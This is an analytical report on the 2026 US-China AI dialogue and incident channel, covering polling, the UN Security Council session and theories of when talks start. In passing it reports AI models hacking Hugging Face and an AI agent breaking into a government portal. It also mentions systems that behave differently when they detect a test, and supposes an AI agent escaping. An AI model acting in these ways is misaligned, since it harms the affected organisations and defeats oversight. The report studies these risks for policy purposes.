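Pollsters asked more about the race with China than about talks with it. The closest question to the talks was in a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May, as Trump was returning from Beijing. It asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI or act independently. Respondents favoured coordination by 51 percent to 49, a gap too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone, so voters were more clearly divided by party than the senators who spoke to Semafor.

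This is only rough evidence of what people thought about the dialogue. They may have taken "other countries" to mean Britain or Japan, with which they might be happier to cooperate than with China. On the other hand, coordinating regulation is a bigger step than agreeing to warn China about an accident, so some who wanted to act alone may have had no objection to an alert channel.

Other polls asked people to choose between safety and the American lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April survey preferred stricter rules even if the United States might fall behind. In a September Politico poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents overall were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization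 On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

The difference may come from the wording of the questions, since "stricter rules" sounds milder than "slow down". In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the wording, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*.

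In an Associated Press-NORC poll published on 8 October, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, and slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Respondents could call every goal important, so the poll does not show what they would give up for human control. The dialogue and the alert channel did not require them to give up anything, which may be one reason they caused so little public argument.

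### The AI companies at the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi met. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, chaired the discussion. He said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

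Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone and that rival countries had worked together on powerful technologies before (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, the scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further and called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

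Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and after that a global alert system. Altman also wanted governments to share incident reports quickly. Roytburg points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Bessent's proposal to China resembled Amodei's alert system. However, Bessent wanted to start with the alerts, which Amodei had put last. Two governments can exchange alerts without verification if each mainly wants to hear about danger, but a ban on a type of weapon needs some way to catch cheats.

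Both companies stood to gain from what they asked for. They sell access to closed models, and Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet demanding testing and verification requirements. Anthropic also had an interest in chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Industry groups were lobbying hard against the two bills in Congress, but Anthropic was an exception, according to Roll Call. OpenAI belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, which led the opposition.

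The warnings can still be sincere despite a commercial interest. Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which weakens the usual excuse that competition leaves companies no choice. Dunya News reported that by the end of September the company had cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns.

Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, disagreed and told the council that the greater risk was control of AI by a few companies and countries. His company distributes models that anyone can download, and OpenAI's models had hacked it that summer. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Hugging Face depends on open models for its business, but the episode is still a problem for anyone who wants to restrict them.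 The same skills are useful for attack and defence, and a safeguard may not be able to detect which one a user intends.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not at the session, but he publicly disagreed with Amodei and Altman in an NBC News interview that week. Meta had a stake in the argument because its models trailed the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a new testing regime would have added to its costs while it was trying to catch up.

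The council had also invited two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The News International's *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks* (2026). Reuters counted executives from three companies at the session, none of them Chinese. If no Chinese developer spoke, the council heard the industry's case for international cooperation almost entirely from American companies.

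The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the American government rejected international controls at the session, while China called for shared global governance. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

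Roytburg takes this as a sign that Trump's public position did not fully match his government's private diplomacy. The two certainly differed in tone, but they were compatible because the alert channel imposed nothing on American companies.

### Governments outside the room

Other countries had reason to feel left out. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The two governments could therefore settle a great deal between themselves, and other countries would have to accept the result.

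Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, put this objection to the Security Council most directly. He said everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about those risks could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals". According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), if a few countries set the pace of frontier AI and held others back through restrictions, a safety agenda could become a way of excluding them. Roytburg quotes his warning that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" and reads it as a criticism of American chip controls or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones.

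Dar did not object to the US-China talks themselves. He wanted confidence-building measures to reduce mistrust and prevent accidental escalation, and an incident channel is one such measure. Pakistan is also close to China and a founding member of its World AI Cooperation Organization, so he was unlikely to criticise China for talking to the US.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing. Poorer countries also often have different priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that before the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July, governments ranked help in building their own abilities first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A US-China dialogue confined to accidents and misuse would do little for a country that mainly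 wants electricity, computers and trained people.

China has tried to meet this demand while also talking to the United States. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. No major Western democracy joined. The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. By the summer of 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union. Both governments were forming separate groups of countries while they prepared to talk to each other.

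American allies might want a part in the incident channel. The government portal that an OpenAI agent broke into that summer was in Australia, but the channel would connect only Washington and Beijing. In June, three months before Bessent's proposal to China, leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met at Évian and discussed sharing information about AI incidents. A wider arrangement would have been possible, though China may be less willing to report its accidents to eight governments than to one.

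Allies also had other disputes with Washington over AI. The Dutch government, for example, was objecting to the Ricketts bill on behalf of ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands might benefit if the talks led to a looser American policy towards China.

### China

Official Chinese coverage favoured modest first steps. On 9 October the state newspaper China Daily reported on a Brookings event where American experts discussed how to begin. Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted "selective sharing", in which the two governments would start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either country. They might cover how to test for loss of control, or how to test systems that behave differently when they detect a test. James Andrew Lewis of the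 Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable model because the two sides saw the risks differently and lacked the data that such negotiations need.

These views suited a government that had never offered to limit its own models. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by only about 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from 9 percent in May. Bessent had said in May that China was willing to talk because the United States was well ahead. Chinese readers could conclude from the new figure that their country was talking as a near equal.

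Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, focused more on how the relationship would be managed. He told ABC News that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact, military dialogue and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". He was speaking of the whole summit, and his description fits the trade talks better than the AI dialogue.

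On 24 November the Chinese business publication Caixin published Gilad Abiri's essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), which calls the agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel a good first step. Abiri points out that an incident report comes only after something has gone wrong, and he argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He sees an obstacle in an American idea that is now government policy. The Trump administration's preference for voluntary measures would certainly make such a discussion difficult.

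Chinese sceptics had been more prominent in the spring, when some experts distrusted joint testing and Fudan University's analysts were wary of Bessent's talk of American values. In July, Chinese AI companies declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The United States was then accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models, so the companies had an obvious reason to keep away. Their refusal shows caution about Congress and its advisers but is weak evidence about the official talks, which went ahead two months later.

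### Timing, content and influence

The timing of the launch affected how much support the talks had. In May, Kim wanted details and Lankford spoke in general terms. The summer's events then made the case for talks more urgent. In September, the House Democrats cited warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI researchers the week before, and the senators pointed to recent safety incidents. Announcing the dialogue during a state visit also exposed it to anger over Iran, Taiwan and trade, but little of that anger was aimed at the AI agreement.

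The objections depended more on content than on timing, and could have been raised at almost any date. Blumenthal feared what China might learn, Schumer feared what it might buy, and Dar objected to a few countries deciding for the rest. The September agreement avoided the first two objections because it did not give China access to models or chips. It also set no rules that other countries would have to accept.

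An effect on the negotiators is harder to find. The table compares what some supporters and critics wanted with what the two governments had announced by 5 December.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI emergencies | House Democrats, Amodei, Altman | Announced on 25 September, without operating rules |
| Common testing standards | House and Senate Democrats | No standards; Bessent expected an exchange of methods |
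| Human control of autonomous systems | Senate Democrats | Unwritten understanding on military AI, described by Bessent |
| Verification of promises | Senate Democrats, Amodei | None announced |
| Mutual pause in development | Senate Democrats, for consideration | None announced |
| Tighter chip controls | Schumer, Warren | Limits on remote use of chips, 16 November |

House Democrats asked for an emergency channel two days before Bessent proposed one in New York, but they can't have given him the idea, because American officials had been quietly discussing such a channel since the spring. Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council three days after Bessent's proposal, too late to have prompted it, although their companies may have influenced the administration privately before then.

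Public concern may have mattered more in November. When Bessent set out his broader programme on the 10th, he had already seen incidents over the summer, letters from Congress and polls showing strong support for human control. But the incidents alone could explain the change.

It is also unclear whether the reaction in Congress led to the tighter chip controls. Democrats had demanded tighter controls for months, but the Commerce Department's restriction on remote access was not one of the two measures they were promoting in September. The reaction did give Trump a political reason to look firm on chips before he met Xi again.

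Chan and Sheehan had hoped the November round would produce a regular structure for the dialogue and some way for the governments to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible, but neither was in place by 5 December.

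## What determines when talks start

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 and the New York meeting of September 2026 were 859 days apart. The first 730 days passed before Trump and Xi's Beijing summit opened. The two leaders agreed there to hold the second meeting, and officials arranged it in the remaining 129 days. A theory of timing therefore mainly has to explain the leaders' decision.

The table lists eleven channels with known dates. Ministers, not leaders, agreed to set up the cyber working group and the British talks with China. For the hotline, the dates show when the agreement was signed and when the line entered service.

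| Channel | Trigger | Agreement | First meeting | Lag in days | First interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline | Cuban missile crisis | 20 June 1963 | 30 August 1963 | 71 | Nothing lasting |
| Strategic arms talks | Fear of a race in missile defences | 1 July 1968 | 17 November 1969 | 504 | Invasion of Czechoslovakia, before the start |
| US-China cyber working group | Report on Chinese army hackers | 13 April 2013 | 8 July 2013 | 86 | Indictments, May 2014 |
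| US-China cybercrime dialogue | Threat of sanctions before a state visit | 25 September 2015 | 1 December 2015 | 67 | Replaced in 2017 |
| US-Russia strategic stability dialogue | First Biden–Putin summit | 16 June 2021 | 28 July 2021 | 42 | Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 |
| US-China nuclear arms talks | Growth of China's arsenal | 15 November 2021 | 6 November 2023 | 721 | Arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 |
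| US-China defence policy talks (restored) | Woodside summit | 15 November 2023 | 8 January 2024 | 54 | None by the end of 2024 |
| US-China AI, first dialogue | Repair of relations; ChatGPT | 15 November 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 181 | Never met again |
| UK-China AI dialogue | New British government | 13 February 2025 | 20 May 2025 | 96 | No confirmed second meeting |
| Japan-France AI dialogue | Leaders' summit | 1 April 2026 | 19 June 2026 | 79 | None known |
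| US-China AI, second dialogue | Claude Mythos; planned summits | 14 May 2026 | 20 September 2026 | 129 | None announced by 5 December 2026 |

### A costly deadlock

The best-known theory of timing in diplomacy comes from William Zartman, an American political scientist. Zartman (2000) argues in *Ripeness* that even a good proposal fails until the parties are ready for it. They become ready when both believe they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither can win by escalating and the deadlock hurts both, though not necessarily equally. Both must also see a way out, which means each thinks that a solution exists, even without a particular one in mind, and that the other side is willing to look for it. A recent or looming catastrophe makes the deadlock harder to bear, but isn't essential.

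Ripeness depends on what the parties believe. If leaders don't feel stuck, the moment isn't ripe, even if an outside observer can prove they are stuck. Zartman also treats ripeness as necessary but not sufficient for talks to start, since governments can let a ripe moment pass.

Zartman observes that parties who finally feel the pressure often adopt ideas that have been around for years. The hotline fits this pattern well, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed a direct link before the Cuban missile crisis made them finish it.

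Zartman's theory fits AI talks less well because he built it on wars. In El Salvador, one of his examples, rebels attacked the main cities in November 1989 and failed to dislodge the government. The rebels learned that they could not start a popular uprising, and the government's supporters learned that the army could not protect them. The United States and China have had no such experience with AI. In both 2023 and 2026, each still hoped to gain from the competition.

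The two governments did face a narrower deadlock in 2026, since neither could keep powerful hacking tools from criminals alone. Bessent's proposed protocol offered a way out, but the harm was still mostly expected. Zartman accepts that expected harm can lead to talks, and cites the South African negotiations of 1990 to 1994, in which both sides acted on fear of what was coming. But he calls preventive diplomacy "unpromising" because parties seldom feel trapped so far ahead.

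Several governments have started AI dialogues, although on that view such dialogues should be rare until there is a disaster. The likely reason is that a dialogue takes only some of their officials' time and doesn't require the kind of sacrifice that ending a war can, where a government may give up its chance of winning. Zartman found few examples of talks that begin because of an attractive opportunity instead of a painful deadlock, but the Japan-France dialogue looks like one.

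### Can anyone see ripeness coming?

Critics have long suspected that analysts recognise a ripe moment only because talks followed it. Kleiboer (1994), in *Ripeness of Conflict*, questioned whether the idea was useful at all. Zartman replies that researchers can look for a deadlock and a way out without knowing what happened next, but he concedes that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will arrive. In *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a United States Institute of Peace guide, he suggests signs to watch for, including mounting losses, new leaders, changes among allies and shifts in what officials say.

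In *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?*, O'Kane (2006) applied ripeness theory to the Northern Ireland peace process and rejected the claim that it helps with prediction, arguing that both the theory and the information needed to apply it are too subjective.

The second US-China dialogue supports his doubts. In early May 2026, someone looking for Zartman's signs would have found Bessent's alarm about the banks and a Treasury official's statement that the presidents would discuss AI. But days before the summit, Aalok Mehta reported that there was almost no support for formal talks among American policymakers. A careful observer could have forecast either result from this evidence.

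The theory is also hard to disprove. Zartman excludes talks that a party enters only to gain time or to satisfy outsiders, and he admits that nobody can reliably identify these at the outset. An analyst could therefore explain away any case that doesn't fit, such as the Geneva meeting, by deciding afterwards that one side was not serious.

Later research has made the idea easier to test. *Whither Ripeness Theory?* (Pruitt, 2005) treats readiness as a matter of degree and considers each side separately. This describes the AI talks better, since neither side had to be desperate for them to start. Jake Sullivan thought the Chinese were less worried than the Americans in 2023 and more worried by 2026, while the Trump administration moved from indifference to interest in a few weeks.

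Readiness theory also covers factions within each country, according to GSDRC, a British research service. Under the theory, a conflict is ripe to the extent that a broad coalition in the political centre wants to settle it. In the United States, such a coalition seems to have formed later. The three senators who spoke to Semafor in May 2026 disagreed about talks, and 46 Democrats in Congress did not write in support until September.

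### Getting to the table

Janice Gross Stein, a Canadian political scientist, studied what governments do between first considering a negotiation and sitting down to it. Pantev's *Negotiating in the Balkans* summarises her conclusions from five case studies published in 1989. A crisis, or the wish to avoid one, started the process. The parties then used preliminary contacts to choose participants and set limits, and in at least half of the cases they fixed an agenda. Even where they produced only a rough agenda, they had established what they would not discuss. When leaders thought that negotiating was risky, reducing uncertainty was their first priority.

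The wish to avoid a crisis fits both US-China AI dialogues better than a painful deadlock does. Stein's work also suggests that officials will take longest to prepare when they disagree about what to exclude. The Geneva talks took 181 days to arrange, and the Chinese delegation still raised the export controls that the Americans had refused to negotiate. The New York talks took 129 days to arrange and excluded the controls. This comparison offers some support for Stein's view, but officials may have had other reasons for arranging the New York talks 52 days faster.

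Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat whose work Pantev also describes, divides preparations for negotiations into three stages, in which the parties define the problem, commit to negotiating, and then make the arrangements. He warns that negotiations will fail if the parties don't share a definition of the problem. Biden and Xi committed to talks in November 2023 without completing the first stage, and their officials still disagreed about the problem when they met six months later. Trump and Xi also announced talks before their governments had publicly agreed on a subject. Leaders can bring a first meeting forward this way, but their officials may spend much of it working out its purpose.

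### Bargaining abroad and at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a "two-level game", in which a leader bargains both with foreign governments and with ministries, companies, legislators and voters at home. The leader's "win-set" is the set of agreements that enough people at home would accept. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap. A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that people at home would reject further concessions.

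Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised economic stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, Japan promised faster growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant while letting himself "be pushed" into a step he privately favoured.

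Bessent may have been in a similar position in 2026. Technology companies had resisted his idea of reviewing models before release, and talks with China gave him another setting to pursue testing and incident reports. Nobody has shown that he planned it this way. He had the standing at home that Putnam considers valuable in a negotiator. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he had helped calm the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, and that the private sector and critical infrastructure operators trusted him.

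The two-level game also helps explain why the September agreement was so limited. Putnam uses "ratification" for any approval a leader needs in practice, including the cooperation of companies. A dialogue and an alert channel required so little of anyone that they fell within almost any American win-set. Putnam adds that leaders have a fixed investment in their existing supporters and policies. Trump had committed heavily to winning the AI race, and the talks he accepted left that policy unchanged.

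#### Elections and new administrations

A government may break a promise by choice, or because it cannot get the promise approved at home, which Putnam calls "involuntary defection". A president about to leave office presents a similar risk, since the successor may drop his agreements. We would therefore expect foreign governments to lose interest in talks as an American election approaches.

That happened to the strategic arms talks in 1968, and probably to the second round of the first AI dialogue in 2024. But Biden and Xi agreed on that dialogue only a year before a presidential election, and the cybercrime dialogue first met when Obama had less than 14 months left in office. The New York meeting took place about six weeks before the 2026 congressional elections. The timing of American elections seems to affect whether talks continue more than whether they start.

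New administrations also take time to start talks. The strategic arms talks opened ten months after Nixon's inauguration, and the New York talks opened 20 months after Trump's second inauguration. Nixon spent some of that time seeking Soviet help over Vietnam, while Trump's advisers had little interest in AI talks at first. Both delays therefore owed as much to policy as to the time needed to appoint people and write instructions.

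#### Does it take a hawk?

Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972 led to the idea that a leader known for toughness can approach an enemy more safely than a conciliatory one, because voters won't suspect him of weakness. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz call the evidence mixed in *The Ratification Premium*. Some studies find that leaders act against their reputations, while others find that they act as expected. The idea also has a logical problem, because a hawk who regularly makes peace will stop being known as a hawk.

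The reaction to the 2026 talks fits the Nixon idea, since Democrats supported them and few Republicans attacked them. But Trump had the same reputation as a hawk throughout 2025, when he held no AI talks, so it cannot explain why he started when he did. Biden, who lacked that reputation, had already opened a dialogue with China.

Kreps and her colleagues argue that a dovish president can compensate by spending more on defence in areas an agreement does not cover. Biden's tightening of chip controls a month before the Woodside summit could have given him similar protection. But there is no evidence that he intended this, and the Trump administration also tightened the controls just before the Shenzhen summit.

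### Frightening events

If shocks start talks, leaders should agree to talk soon after a frightening event, regardless of their schedules. Trump and Xi agreed to talk 37 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Biden and Xi agreed 350 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, too long for the release to have determined the date. The Cuban missile crisis led to a signed hotline agreement in about eight months, but the US and Chinese defence ministries took almost seven years after the Hainan collision to agree on a telephone link.

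Some shocks have instead hindered talks. Trump treated DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model in January 2025 as a reason to compete harder. Snowden's disclosures damaged the cyber working group just before its first meeting, and the balloon incident of 2023 led to another refused call.

A danger that threatens both countries seems more likely to lead to useful talks than news that one of them is getting ahead or cheating. This would explain the different responses to Mythos and DeepSeek, though it isn't a firm rule. The two governments agreed on a cyber working group about two months after the Mandiant report accused China of cheating, but China was denying the accusation at the time, and the group achieved little.

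Shocks also affect what talks cover. Without Mythos, Bessent would have had less reason to choose criminals and hacking as topics. In November 2026 he expected the need for "new areas of risk management" to grow as AI advanced, according to The Straits Times. However, the incidents of that summer did not bring the first meeting forward, and officials missed Bessent's July target and met in September.

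### The summit calendar

Putnam points out that leaders gain from appearing on the world stage even when they agree on little. He thought that by 1988 Western summits had already come to emphasise publicity over substance, because this brought leaders the political benefits without requiring a difficult agreement. An AI dialogue is well suited to this kind of summit.

A summit can affect both when the leaders reach their agreement and when officials first meet. The first effect is clear in 2026, when each known step on AI between the two governments came at a presidential meeting or within days of one. The best evidence for the second is from New York, where officials met four days before Xi's meeting with Trump at the White House. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) describes the officials as setting the stage for that meeting. Bessent said they had resumed where they "left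 off in Beijing", according to Mueller. The US-China nuclear arms talks followed the same pattern. After a wait of nearly two years, officials met on 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit.

Bilateral AI talks do not always start around a leaders' summit. When the United States and China held talks in Geneva, their presidents were not due to meet for another six months. Britain and China held their dialogue without a leaders' summit. When the US and Chinese presidents met at Busan in October 2025, they named AI as a field for cooperation, but the meeting produced no AI dialogue.

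Summits may also have less effect on when talks start than they appear to. Leaders tend to meet when relations are improving, and better relations make other talks easier. But improving relations alone would not explain why two first meetings took place within ten days of a summit.

### Ahead, behind or level

Bessent attributed the 2026 talks to the United States' lead in AI. He repeated this explanation on 16 September, telling Curi and Caputo that his country "remains the leader in AI" and was open to discussing shared risks. Zartman would instead expect talks to start at what he calls a ripe moment, when the stronger side is slipping and the weaker is rising, so that both approach equality.

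It is hard to predict when talks will start from the two countries' relative positions, because governments negotiate for several reasons at once. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three: disarmament, stability and advantage. A leading country may want rules that preserve its lead, while the country behind may hope to use the same talks to catch up.

The two longest waits in the table were for nuclear talks, which the weaker side had reason to delay. China was behind in AI in both 2024 and 2026, yet its officials came to a first meeting within about six months each time. A government that is behind has reason to avoid limits on what it can build, but the AI talks never threatened to impose any, so China probably had much less reason to delay them.

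American decisions about talks only partly fit Bessent's view. The United States agreed to talks in 2023, when its lead looked large, held none after DeepSeek appeared to close the gap in 2025, and returned to them after Mythos. But Sullivan had found Trump's advisers uninterested during the transition, before DeepSeek released its model, so the apparent loss of the lead cannot have caused their lack of interest.

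Singer is more concerned with whether the two countries understand the dangers equally well. He notes that the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. American officials could now discuss testing with Chinese researchers who had done it. Singer thought there would "never be a good time" for such diplomacy but considered 2026 much better than 2024. His argument is more about whether a meeting will be useful than when it will happen, since leaders agreed to the first dialogue without this common ground.

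### Trade, Taiwan and other business

Talks may also wait for progress on an unrelated dispute. The tariff war of 2025 fits this explanation, and in 1969 Nixon tried to make the strategic arms talks wait for Soviet help over Vietnam. But Biden and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue within a month of new American chip restrictions. In 2024 China announced a second AI round about six weeks after suspending the nuclear talks over Taiwan, so it evidently decides case by case which talks to stop.

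Linking AI to another subject can also help talks start. Putnam uses "synergistic linkage" for deals in which progress on one subject makes another acceptable at home, as at Bonn. The 2026 arrangement was looser, because neither government is known to have traded anything for the AI dialogue. The trade talks provided a venue, a date and negotiators who knew each other. Curi and Caputo's sources expected the New York discussion to cover AI, trade and rare earths over several hours, with a flexible agenda.

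Using the chip controls to force China into talks would be riskier. Zartman warns that pain can harden resistance. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, American pressure only strengthened Iran's belief that it was right to hold out. China has responded to the controls partly by making more of its own chips, which reduces whatever bargaining power the controls gave the United States.

### What eleven cases can show

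The table includes only talks that took place, and this selection bias distorts the results in two ways. It makes launches look quicker than they are, because a promised meeting that never happens has no launch lag. The second round that China announced in August 2024 is missing for this reason. The bias also makes common conditions look like causes. Summits came before many launches, but the table does not count the summits that led to no talks.

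The cases are not independent, because six of the eleven involve the United States and China, and Biden and Xi agreed to two of those on the same day. With about half a dozen explanations to choose from and only two US-China dialogues on AI, it is easy to find one that fits both.

Comparing the second dialogue with the months before it is more informative, because the same president and Treasury secretary were in office. Trump and Xi planned several meetings after Busan, but the United States made no public move towards an official AI dialogue in the 159 days between Busan and the Mythos announcement. Seventeen days after the announcement, a Treasury official said that the presidents would discuss AI. A planned summit was evidently not enough by itself to start talks. Mythos came when a summit was already close, so we don't know whether it would have been enough without one. The presidents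 might also have announced some AI talks in Beijing without Mythos, because Chinese experts had been asking for them since January.

The G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026 is a modest test of whether talks start mainly because of the summit calendar or because of shocks. If the calendar is the main cause, the two presidents should announce something on AI there even without a new shock. If they announce nothing, that would be some evidence for shocks, although a dispute over the expiring tariff truce could also prevent an announcement.

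## What an early start is thought to achieve

Mythos and a busy summit calendar help to explain why the second US-China dialogue started when it did, but they don't show whether an earlier start would have done any good. That is hard to judge partly because "early" can mean before a crisis, before the technology spreads, or before the two sides agree on what they want, and the same talks can be early by one measure and late by another.

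The Washington-Moscow hotline opened ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, but nearly four years before the war in which the leaders first relied on it. The strategic arms talks opened late for a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, because the United States had already tested them. The US-China incident channel of September 2026 came before any known AI accident had brought the two countries close to a clash, but after the technology had spread. According to estimates in China Daily, the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 15 percent on benchmark scores early in 2026, and most of that gap had closed by October. The Geneva meeting of 2024 came too early, before the delegations had agreed on its purpose.

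The reason for starting talks early depends on what "early" means. Governments that start before a crisis want to have something ready to use when one comes. If talks start before a technology spreads, fewer companies and countries have to agree, and limits are easier to check. The case for starting before two governments know what they want to discuss is weaker, though meeting is one way for them to work that out.

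### A line in place before the accident

The simplest argument for an early channel is that there would be no time to set one up after an accident. If an AI agent escapes or an autonomous drone fires by mistake, the other government may have only hours to decide whether it is under attack. Rivals need months to set up a line. The hotline between Washington and Moscow took more than eight months from the American proposal of December 1962 to its first day of service, even though both governments wanted it.

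Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reviewed hotlines between governments in *Call me, maybe? Hotlines and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He has since argued for using them in frontier AI as one of several layers of defence. Much safety work tries to prevent accidents, but governments also need ways to contain those that still happen.

The history of existing hotlines is a good reason to doubt the argument for starting early. Chinese officials left American calls unanswered in 2001 and 2023, even though a phone line was available. The United States and the Soviet Union also built their hotline quickly once they saw the need in a crisis, so perhaps governments can safely wait to begin AI talks.

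Supporters can reply that waiting for a crisis to teach the lesson means somebody has to live through it, and that after the Hainan collision it still took seven years to set up a defence telephone link. They can also point out that operators who exchange a test message every hour know that the line works and that somebody is at the other end, and that answering it is not a political decision. Governments can establish that routine much more easily in quiet times. This reply seems right, but it supports a line in regular use, which is more than either government has announced for the AI channel.

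### What two years of waiting could cost

An invented example shows how much the timing might matter. Suppose that AI incidents serious enough that one government must contact the other happen at random, an average of 0.3 times a year. The chance of at least one incident in *t* years is then 1 − e^(−0.3*t*).

If two governments start work today and open a line after 181 days, the time it took to arrange the Geneva meeting, the chance of a serious incident before the line opens is about 14 percent. If they wait two years before starting, the chance of an incident during the wait is about 45 percent, rising to 53 percent when the 181 days of work are included.

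The early line makes a difference only to incidents that happen after it opens and before the two years are up, a period of 549 days. The chance of at least one in that period is 36 percent. (It is more than 45 minus 14 because some unlucky governments would have one incident during the set-up and another afterwards.)

This still assumes that somebody answers. The next table shows what happens to the 36 percent if they often don't.

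| Share of calls that get a timely answer | Chance that the early line carries at least one answered call in the 549 days |
|---|---|
| All | 36% |
| Half | 20% |
| One in ten | 4% |

If the governments instead take twice as long to open the line, 362 days, but always answer it, their chance of at least one answered call within the two years is 26 percent. That is higher than if they open the line on time and answer half the calls. Under these assumptions, it would be worth taking the extra six months to agree who will answer and to practise.

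The calculation also leaves out other factors. An answered call may not help, because the person who answers may know nothing or may lie. Governments without a special line can still use embassies, and the trade negotiators of 2026 already knew how to reach each other, so the benefit of the line is smaller than the table indicates. But the rate of incidents will probably rise as AI agents become more capable and more common, which would make waiting more harmful. The result also depends heavily on this rate, which nobody has measured. At 0.1 incidents a year, the chance of at least one within two years is 18 percent, and at one a year it is 86 percent.

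Even the 181 days are generous, because the Geneva meeting did not produce a line.

### Shared terms

A government that receives a warning also has to understand it. American and Chinese experts have found that they read phrases such as "human control" differently, and the five nuclear powers took several years to agree on a glossary. If officials need common terms on the day of an accident, they should start working them out years ahead.

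Early talks may, however, settle on terms that soon go out of date. Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold for the computation used in training, above which companies had to report a model to the government. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later. If the two countries had based a shared definition on that threshold, the definition would have lost its legal basis in the United States.

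The parallel glossaries from the unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua talks suggest a way around this. A duty officer who knows that the Chinese term is broader than the English one can ask the right question, and the two teams can revise an entry without renegotiating anything. This work is useful but doesn't need ministers, since the teams did it for years without an official dialogue.

### Officials who know one another

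People tend to believe a warning more readily when they know the sender, and they get to know each other only by meeting repeatedly. This is the argument for having officials and technical experts start meeting before they have anything urgent to settle.

The best historical evidence for an early start comes from permissive action links (PALs), devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined this kind of help between rivals in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws on his study and gives two reasons why the sharing was possible. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental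 escalation, and early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

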